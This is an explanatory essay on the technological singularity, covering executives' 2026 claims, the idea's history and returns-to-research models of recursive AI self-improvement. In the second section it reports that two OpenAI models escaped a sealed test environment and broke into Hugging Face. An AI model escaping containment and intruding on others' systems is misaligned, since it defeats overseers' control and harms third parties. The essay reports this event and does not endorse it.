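# The technological singularity: a forecast of a break in progress, or a way of expressing present unease about AI

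## What "the singularity" means and the two ways to read it

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so strange, that earlier trends and models stop applying. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) is the cause, because once machines can do the research that produces better machines, progress no longer depends on the speed of human thought. Mathematicians discussed the idea in the 1950s, science-fiction writers and futurists spread it from the 1980s onward, and since 2025 the heads of several AI companies have used the word to describe the present.

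People read talk of the singularity in two ways. The forecast reading takes it as a claim about a coming break in technological progress, which later events will confirm or refute. The lens reading holds that it mainly expresses and organises present concerns about technology and society, whatever machines go on to do. Both can be right, because a prediction that people believe out of fear may still come true. Even a false prediction may influence how people spend a great deal of money. Evidence for one reading is therefore not evidence against the other, and each needs to be tested separately.

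### The declarations of 2026

In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said on the *Moonshots* podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". The Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) reported the remark alongside the closing of a $20 billion funding round for xAI. Musk compared the singularity to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, and said that AI was already growing exponentially. Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site, also quotes him as declaring that "2026 is the year of the Singularity", and notes that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can handle any intellectual task a person can) by 2025. By the end of January he had made a weaker claim, commenting on a social network where AI agents post messages to one another that it was "Just the very early stages of the singularity"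 (Fortune, 2026).

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that humanity was past the event horizon, though Fortune (2025) noted that he did not yet mean completely automated self-improvement. He went further on the *Relentless* podcast of 25 July 2026, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Altman still sounded cheerful. According to ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, he said that he and his colleagues were now in the moment they used to discuss "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". Musk agreed in a post on X that month, writing, "We are in the Singularity."

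Others have since given their own accounts of how close the singularity is. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, prefers the phrase "the foothills of the singularity". The payments company Stripe told its investors that the singularity began on 1 January 2026, but conceded that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" (quoted in TechSpot). Gizmodo mocked the idea that the amount of money passing through Stripe could mark the singularity.

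None of these speakers named a criterion that the others accept. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, no executive had defined the word at all. He tried several definitions himself. Technology has not grown beyond human control, he argued, because people can still switch it off, and humans have plainly not merged with machines through brain implants. The critics do not share a criterion either. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), wanted to see machines that set their own goals and sustain themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez also saw a problem with Altman's usage. If the transformation begins while people remain in charge and daily life feels normal, then any new AI capability may count as a sign of it, and it becomes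 hard to say what would show that it had not begun.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The expectation predates the term "singularity". Alan Turing ended a 1951 lecture by saying that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *The Singularity Prophets*, Current Affairs, 2020).

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) used the word in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, and the sentence contains nothing about intelligent machines.

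"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics, and an apt one here. The function 1/x has a simpler kind of singularity at zero, where its values grow without limit. The function e^(1/z), where z is a complex number, has an essential singularity at zero. In any neighbourhood of that point, its values come as close as you like to every complex number, so it has no limit there, not even infinity. We can't know now whether either man had this in mind. But Ulam remarks a page later that von Neumann drew his forecasts from history by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is known, but it can't assign a value at an essential singularity. Ulam found von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War "amazingly correct", but thought his fear of another calamity almost immediately afterwards was wrong.

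The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in a paper often dated to 1965, supplied the mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition that later retellings often drop.

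Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, tied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. Vinge was a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and he had seen other writers run into "an opaque wall across the future" when their most careful extrapolations led to something they could not describe. He defined the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He described four possible routes to it: superhumanly intelligent computers, large computer networks that become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be "a glut of technical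 riches, never properly absorbed".

The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He uses it to mean a merger of people with their machines, which he predicts for 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his expectation that people will by then have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold. It traces the name to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. Here the function is the rate of progress.

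### Three meanings

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted this inheritance into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps produce later ones, while people intuitively expect roughly as much change in the future as in the past. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so one can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive.

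The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, until machines far exceed human intelligence. When such a loop would run away and when it would die out is a separate mathematical question.

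The idea of the singularity as a prediction horizon comes from Vinge. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, that future is wholly unpredictable to us, for the same reason that a chess player weaker than the computer Deep Blue can't predict its moves.

Yudkowsky's main observation is that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Someone who extends today's curves for computer hardware to 2099 denies both that prediction fails once machines outthink people and that progress will leave the old curve when machines take over the research. One can add that exponential growth has a constant rate, with every doubling taking the same time, so its curve has no special point. If Kurzweil's curves continue, earlier trends still apply, and only people's expectations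 have failed. The same goes for Musk's appeal to exponential growth and for "the AI exponential", the phrase that Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic prefers, according to Axios. A steady exponential can change the world enormously without a discontinuity, meaning a sudden jump in level or a lasting change in the rate of progress.

Good's intelligence explosion could happen without accelerating change or, at least for a while, a prediction horizon. Suppose that a laboratory hands its research over to its AI systems. The systems produce a better generation in twelve months, that generation produces the next in six, and the one after that takes three. By then the machines outdo every human expert at every intellectual task, but the process stops because the laboratory has run out of electricity and chips. An intelligence explosion has taken place. Outside the laboratory, though, drug trials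 still take years, power stations still need permits and builders, and national output still grows by a couple of per cent a year. No broad measure of technological change has accelerated. An economist who ignored the explosion and extended last year's trends would get next year nearly right, so there is no prediction horizon yet either. The case is not so far-fetched. Axios itself cautions that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, since companies would have to reorganise their work and governments would have to learn.

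The distinctions also help in assessing the objections to Altman. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that a singularity must be recursive, with the system repeatedly improving itself, and that machine intelligence must exceed human intelligence. They find neither. They point out that a language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, and that the model that broke into Hugging Face was identical before and after the break-in. This is true, but Good's loop requires machines that design their successors, and a frozen model can do that if its work goes into training the next one. Riemer and Peter make a better point when they add that humans still start the process that produces today's improvements. This raises the question of how much of the work humans do, which can be measured.

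Their other objection is that humans and machines cannot be ranked on a single scale, so it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. This seems right about a loose phrase like "smarter than us". But it does not apply to Good's definition, which requires a machine to beat humans at every intellectual activity, because each activity can be checked separately without a common scale. His threshold is therefore very high, and a system that proves theorems but fails at something a child can do has not met it.

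### What a testable forecast needs

A forecast of a break in progress has to state which quantity will depart from its trend, by how much, and by when. It must also give the earlier trend, since "faster" is meaningless without a baseline, and say how long the change has to last, so that a single good year doesn't count.

A Forbes analysis, summarised by the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, gives three sensible signs of an intelligence explosion. AI would take over most of the research cycle while the human contribution kept shrinking, gains in one field would carry over to others, and each generation of AI would help build a markedly stronger successor in less time than the last. A measurable forecast might be that, by the end of 2030, AI systems do at least nine-tenths of the work of designing and training their successors, and the time needed for a given gain in capability has fallen below half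 its 2024 to 2026 average and stayed there for three generations of models. These figures are illustrative, and someone who expects slower or faster change would choose others, but people who disagree today could check at the end of 2030 whether the forecast was right.

A forecast of accelerating change needs a broader measure, such as world output or output per person, and a claim about how quickly it will double. A forecaster might say that world output will double in under ten years at some point before 2045. Rapid improvement in computer chips or AI models alone would not be enough, because the claim concerns technological change as a whole.

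Vinge came closer to this standard than most of his successors. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what would happen without a singularity. Hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate increasingly complex design work, and nothing would ever "wake up".

The prediction horizon is much harder to test. It claims that forecasters will be unable to know what life is like beyond the horizon, so any definite prediction about that life would contradict it. The only thing left to check is whether forecasts fail, and they often fail without a singularity. Von Neumann, for example, predicted a postwar calamity that did not come. Failed forecasts would count as evidence only if they became more common than usual and stayed that way.

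The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on a traveller who falls into a black hole, crosses the event horizon, and finds that "everything still seems the same as before". If the singularity is like that, we can't tell from a calm day in 2026 whether we have already crossed it or never will. Musk's "point of no return" also shifts the meaning from being unable to see ahead to being unable to go back. These are different conditions, since a driver on a motorway without exits cannot turn round but can still see for miles.

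Organisers of forecasting tournaments could test a weak version of the horizon claim by scoring predictions made, say, one year ahead on a fixed range of subjects every year. A lasting fall in accuracy as AI takes over more research would support this version. It would not be evidence for or against the strong version, which asserts that the future is unknowable in principle and which no record of forecasts could establish.

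### Three claims in the lens reading

The lens reading also covers more than one claim. It may mean that talk of a singularity expresses present unease, that the great break is already behind or around us, or that expecting a singularity itself changes society. The first claim is about why people believe in a singularity, the second is about history, and the third is about the effects of the expectation, so evidence for one does not settle the others.

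An essay from the Social Science Research Council, an American organisation for social research, argues that AI prophets foretell chaos followed by peace, as older apocalypses did, and that their warnings therefore matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". This inference is weak, because people moved by old fears can still be right about a present danger, and their warnings have to be checked against the evidence. Ancient anxieties also differ from present unease. If talk of the singularity draws on something ancient and constant, the amount of it should not vary much from year to year. If it draws on worry about jobs or distrust of AI companies, it should rise and fall with those, which can be tested within a few years.

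The people who talk loudest about the singularity in 2026 sound delighted. "I've been waiting for this my whole life," Altman said. The claim must therefore either cover hope as well as fear or apply only to the audience. Current Affairs suggests that singularity talk leads attention away from present troubles. It quotes the investor Peter Thiel as saying that people think far too much about climate change and far too little about AI, and objects that he does not mean the AI that companies already use to spy on people and manipulate them. A defender of the lens reading could answer that avoidance is also a way of expressing unease, but if both attention and avoidance count as evidence for the claim, it can't be proved wrong.

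More talk about the singularity is also not enough to confirm the unease reading, because the forecast reading predicts it too. Vinge expected that as the singularity drew near it would "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs till the notion becomes a commonplace". The way to separate the two readings is to look at when talk increases, and whether it follows advances in capability or scares. The Hugging Face breach is a poor test because it was both a feat of machine capability and a scare. Better tests would be a wave of layoffs in a month without any notable new model, or a scientific advance that threatens nobody.

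Von Neumann made an early version of the historical claim. In a 1955 essay for Fortune magazine, he described the world as being in "a rapidly maturing crisis", which he attributed to the limited size of the planet. He argued that the industrial revolution had been able to continue safely because it always had more territory to spread into, and that this territory ran out in the first half of the twentieth century. His readers were therefore already living through the break he described. The statistician Cosma Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell have since argued that the singularity lies in the past, in the industrial transformation of society. A past break does not rule out a future one, and may even make it more believable. The historical claim contradicts the forecast reading only if it also includes the claim that no future break will be comparable.

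The claim about effects does not depend on whether machines will ever improve themselves. The scholar Petr Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. Smaller effects are easy to find. Axios reports that a company called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, and that several of Google's top researchers have left to found another company, Discovery Loop, which plans to start by using an automated research system to improve its own AI. The Forbes analysis in Vesti.bg notes that Altman sells the systems he is judging, and that the label may sway investors, politicians and customers. It adds that this does not make him wrong but does raise the burden of proof. These examples do not show how much of the money would have gone into AI anyway, for ordinary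 commercial reasons.

The two readings can reinforce each other. Investors fund research into self-improving machines because they expect such machines, and that research might produce them. If it does, the forecast will have been correct, and the expectation will have helped bring the machines about.

### What each claim predicts

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
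| Forecast: accelerating change | Doubling times for broad measures, such as output per person, grow shorter and keep doing so | Doubling times stay level or lengthen even after AI has spread through the economy |
| Forecast: intelligence explosion | AI does most AI research, and each generation arrives sooner than the last | AI does nearly all the research and the pace of improvement does not rise |
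| Forecast: prediction horizon | Forecasts made a fixed time ahead become lastingly less accurate | Accuracy holds up after machines surpass people at most intellectual work |
| Lens: the talk expresses present unease | Singularity talk rises after layoffs and social shocks more than after advances in AI | The talk follows advances in AI closely and hardly responds to layoffs or shocks |
| Lens: the break is behind or around us | Past changes in output, population and daily life exceed anything since | Later changes exceed them on the same measures |
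| Lens: the expectation changes society | Firms and governments that expect a singularity act differently from similar ones that do not | Both groups spend, hire and regulate alike |

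## Theory: when self-improving machines would produce a break

I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Whether it would do so depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Researchers have since included that quantity in models and tried to measure it.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good starts from the prediction that people will build a machine that outdoes them at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He left the next step implicit, but the philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010). Since people designed the machine, and it is better at design than they are, it can design a machine better than itself. This follows from Good's definition, but his conclusion that successive machines will leave human intelligence far behind does not, because the improvements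 could shrink so quickly that they add up to very little. For example, if the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, the second is 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence keeps rising but never gets more than about 21 per cent above the designers' level.

Chalmers bases his version of the argument on three premises: AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and superintelligence will follow within decades of that. By superintelligence he means AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of interest in building such systems, or active efforts to prevent them.

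He offers two arguments for human-level AI. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. His argument for going beyond human level relies on what he calls extendible methods, which can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Programmers can usually improve a program, or improve a learning algorithm or give it more to learn from. Brain emulation is an exception, because a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain.

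For the last premise, which goes from slightly superhuman machines to vastly superhuman ones, Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis need not hold for ever. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 successive gains of 10 per cent are enough, even if the returns collapse after that.

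Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing people. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, but that it allowed Turing to design a computer while the average human designed nothing of importance. This makes it plausible that a small advantage can matter a great deal at one moment in a field's history. For the thesis to hold, the same advantage would also have to matter just as much after Turing's successors had used up the easier ideas.

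The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if it works for one measure, it will fail for some rescaled version, such as the logarithm. Machines that score 10, 100 and 1,000 on one scale score 1, 2 and 3 on the logarithmic one, where the proportionate gains shrink. So the thesis has no definite content until someone says what the numbers measure. Chalmers avoids this problem by replacing general intelligence with any ability, provided that systems with more of it can create successors with proportionately more still. Programming might be one such ability. This leaves open whether the abilities people care about, such as doing science or making peace, would rise along with it.

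Even if the proportionality thesis is true, progress may not speed up. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last and takes a year to build, the result is ordinary exponential growth, with no break. Chalmers therefore distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", and quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time. Once the designers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling still takes two calendar years, but the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series ends four years after it began. A forecast of accelerating progress therefore needs estimates of both how much each generation improves on the last and how long it takes to build.

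### How the returns to research decide the outcome

A simple model combines the two. Let S be the performance of AI software on a fixed stock of chips, and let C be all the research that has gone into it so far. Suppose that

S = C^r

The exponent r stands for the returns to research, which is the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Now let AI do all the research, so that software twice as good does research twice as fast. With suitable units, C then grows at the rate S:

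dC/dt = S = C^r

To double S, the researchers have to multiply C by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But they also work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and the doublings keep getting shorter. If r is 1, they all take the same time, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, they keep getting longer.

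In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this with AI systems that each write one paper a month. One system takes two months to write the two papers needed to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four systems need four and a half. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the doublings get closer and closer together, approaching a limit eight months from the start.

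The same arithmetic works for any r. If the first doubling takes 12 months and r = 1.5, each later doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, so the next three take 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. These times form a geometric series that sums to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 58 months, at which point performance in the model becomes infinite. This is called hyperbolic growth. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, so performance keeps growing but remains finite at any date.

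| Returns to research (r) | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | Length of the fifth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 39 months | 53 years |
| 0.9 | 2.16 | 1.08 | 16 months | 14.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 1.88 | 0.94 | 9 months | 7.7 years |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 5 months | 4.4 years |

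The table suggests that the threshold at r = 1 matters less in practice than in the mathematics. At r = 1.1 the curve reaches infinity after about 16 years, and at r = 0.9 it never does, but an observer would struggle to tell the two curves apart over the first few doublings. An estimate that puts r "just above 1" is therefore a weak reason to expect dramatic change soon.

Nobody expects performance to become infinite, as it does in the equation. A fixed set of chips has a finite energy supply and can carry out a finite number of operations per second, and a program can get only so much out of them. As software approaches that limit, further research gains less and less, so r falls. Suppose the limit lies a little above a thousandfold improvement and r stays at 1.5 until then. The tenth doubling takes six weeks and ends in month 52, after which the curve flattens. The effect of this steep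 but finite rise would depend mainly on how far the first self-improving systems are from the limit. Chalmers thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near what physics allows. Eth and Davidson say it is extremely uncertain where the limit lies.

Even a fizzle could bring a large jump in technology. Eth and Davidson expect that when AI can first do all the work of AI research, companies will be able to run the equivalent of far more researchers than they employ now, and that this alone might cut the doubling time of software to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is only 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year, even as progress slows. So r determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but the level of technology could jump suddenly either way.

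### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing the growth of software performance with the growth of the human effort behind it. Eth and Davidson take most of their figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch's central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, and 1.1 for linear programming. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that the returns for language models were at least as high as for vision. Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1, and that software could therefore improve faster and faster even if the number of chips stayed the same.

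Four of these five central estimates are above 1, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Satisfiability solvers and linear programming are very different from the systems that would do AI research, and the range for vision includes values at which progress fizzles. The vision figure also concerns the resources needed to train a system, while the model above depends on how much research a trained system can do. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated returns for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with ranges that lie on both sides of 1. They found compounding returns quite plausible at face value, but argued that the available measures of research input and output are too imperfect to settle much.

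The likely errors could make Epoch's estimate of r too low or too high. Epoch measures effort by the number of researchers in a field. If a boom drew in less able people, effort grew more slowly than the headcount and the true r is higher. But researchers also had many more chips to experiment with each year. If these chips account for part of the progress, total effort grew faster than the headcount and the true r is lower.

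A more recent paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026), assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which puts r at exactly 1. Both inputs are rough. The paper also lists estimates that algorithms improve tenfold a year, or 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models. If effort still triples, these give an r of about 2.1 and 0.8 respectively. The published growth rates are therefore compatible with both a runaway process and one that dies out.

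More elaborate models do not remove this problem. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and a co-author, estimates the size and speed of such an explosion. One reader objected that half of the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make crude guesses look like evidence. Crude estimates can help show which quantities matter, but they can't establish that r is above 1.

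In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that growth in a particular quantity will accelerate and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He criticizes the version in which the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. He argues that its defenders assume far more growth than they have supported, and that familiar obstacles, such as the growing difficulty of finding good ideas, count against it. One can answer that the hypothesis requires rapid growth only over a limited range, as in Chalmers's 49 steps, and that there are now some measurements for part of that range. But all of them come from human researchers working with a growing supply of chips. Thorstad's objection therefore still applies to the assumption that the same r would hold for machine researchers far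 above human level with a fixed supply.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) summarises their finding that research effort rose while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that steady progress in technologies from agriculture to semiconductors takes an ever larger research effort. If the same is true of AI, self-improvement may seem bound to peter out.

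That conclusion is too quick, because the returns model already assumes that ideas get harder to find. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 59 per cent more research than the one before, but progress still accelerates because the research workforce has doubled in the meantime. In the industries that Bloom and his colleagues studied, improving the product did not enlarge the research workforce. A better crop variety does not produce more plant scientists, for example, so agricultural research can keep up only if someone hires them. In AI, the product could also do the research. The outcome then depends on whether ideas get harder to find more quickly than the machines get better at finding them, which cannot be determined from rising research spending alone.

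*From Grind to Grasp* adds that an improvement can take more work than the last and still arrive sooner, if more people work in parallel or no longer have to repeat what others have done. Writing, printing and digital networks all helped in this way. Bloom's findings are still a serious objection to the view that automation alone would lead to an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues make this criticism of Good, who inferred an explosion directly from machines that design better machines.

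A test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives some direct evidence of how quickly current AI systems run out of ideas. It used a public contest in which programmers try to shorten the training time of a small language model called NanoGPT. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that human contributors had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, and that most of this time goes into ideas that fail. It then had six AI models start from the March 2026 record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The returns on human work fell much more slowly.

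Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. It quickly clears the fruit it can reach, and sending it round the same tree again achieves little. But a stronger model may reach higher branches. The NanoGPT experiment measures the effect of spending more money on an agent of fixed ability, whereas an intelligence explosion depends on the effect of increasing ability. The published curve also comes from a single run on one heavily optimised task, so it describes the agents of mid-2026 better than it predicts what their successors will do.

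### Chips, experiments and waiting

AI research requires computing power, or "compute", to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of models, and nearly all the rest for experiments and other development work. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

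How serious this is depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. A good researcher can often learn as much from a small test as a mediocre one learns from a large test, and can drop a bad idea without testing it. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them as progress continues. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the substitution from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their findings were inconclusive.

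A subtler version of the objection concerns the kind of algorithmic progress that people have made so far. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic advances helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean with a deliberately extreme example, in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute for training. Better algorithms then raise capability only while A is below T. With a fixed number of chips, capability cannot exceed T², however good the algorithms become.

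If the real world resembled this example, r would look high in the historical data, when compute was growing fast, and would collapse once compute stopped growing. But past researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected more compute every year. AI researchers without that prospect might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. There is no good data on how much they would find, because researchers at the frontier have had little reason to look.

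Training a new model can take months, and this delay may limit progress as much as the supply of chips. If each generation took at least three months and could improve on the last by no more than a fixed factor, growth would be exponential at best. Eth and Davidson reply that algorithmic improvements also shorten training, so a laboratory could train each generation a little faster than the last. This seems right, but a laboratory that uses its gains to finish sooner can't also use them to train a larger model.

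A company also can't always finish a research project in half the time by doubling the number of people or machines on it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI whose title includes the claim that "parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity" even after machines do all the research. Suppose, in the returns model, that doubling the number of AI researchers yields only 1.6 times as much research, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. Progress then runs away only if r exceeds about 1.5, rather than 1. This correction does not apply to every published estimate, because human researchers also get in one another's way, and an r calculated from headcounts already includes that loss.

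### Limits outside the software

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main limits lie in how people and organisations adopt AI. They distinguish adoption from the invention of new AI methods and from the work of turning those methods into products. Adoption is slower, they argue, and moves at the pace of human and institutional change. A hospital has to test a diagnostic system, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes, and a more intelligent system would not speed up all of these steps.

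This is a strong objection to the forecast of accelerating change in society as a whole, but a weaker one to an intelligence explosion, which could take place inside a few laboratories. In their model, Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, and the economists think an acceleration confined to them is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect the fastest progress in work that machines can check for themselves, such as software and mathematics, and slow progress in messier fields. Chalmers had allowed for the same possibility when he asked whether programming ability would bring other abilities with it.

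A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the laboratories are not so isolated. They need money for chips, and electricity and permits for data centres. If progress depends on more compute, slow adoption will hold back research by limiting revenue. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and put the value of projects cancelled over three years at $85 billion. Chalmers, too, thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, with people or machines choosing not to build the next system.

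The disagreement is therefore about compute. If better software alone is enough, an explosion could be well under way before outside limits have much effect. But if each generation needs more chips than the last, the speed of the feedback loop also depends on the pace of construction, investment and politics. The economist William Nordhaus has looked for a similar acceleration in the economy as a whole, where these outside limits fully apply.

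### Is the feedback strong enough now?

In the returns model AI does all the research, which is not yet the case. Cunningham and colleagues ask what happens while people still do much of it. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips. This requires the following product to exceed 1:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms

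As above, they set r, the returns to research, at 1. They measure capability with Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. From the past relation between scores and training compute, they estimate the last term at 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so the pace drops unless the 4.5 extra points double the research effort. This requires roughly 15 per cent more research effort for every point.

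Nobody has measured the figure, so the economists estimate it roughly. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. At the start of that period, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

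The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the economists say, because it rests on the engineers' impressions. Research also depends on chips as well as engineering, so even an accurate figure would overstate the growth of research effort. Both points strengthen the conclusion that the feedback fell short over this period. On the economists' numbers, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half. Without more people or chips, each further doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

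The conclusion is nevertheless sensitive to the returns to research. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is one of the paper's estimates, and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9. But research effort may also have been growing faster than the assumed threefold, which would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

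Several developments could push the feedback over the threshold. The most important is that each extra point of capability may come to raise research productivity by more. The economists point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised it far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models were of little use in research. If AI takes over the tasks that still hold projects up, an extra point could soon add more than 15 per cent. Better models also earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and the calculation leaves this loop out. The feedback could stay below the threshold if experiments or data become scarce, or if agents keep running out of ideas as quickly as they did in the NanoGPT experiment.

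The feedback could also cross the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, the total would fall only by half. Progress would be rapid for a while and then stall until someone improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A laboratory might see several generations of models arrive faster and faster during a growth spurt, as in the early stages of an intelligence explosion. To tell the two apart, it would have to check whether the compute needed for the remaining steps was also falling.

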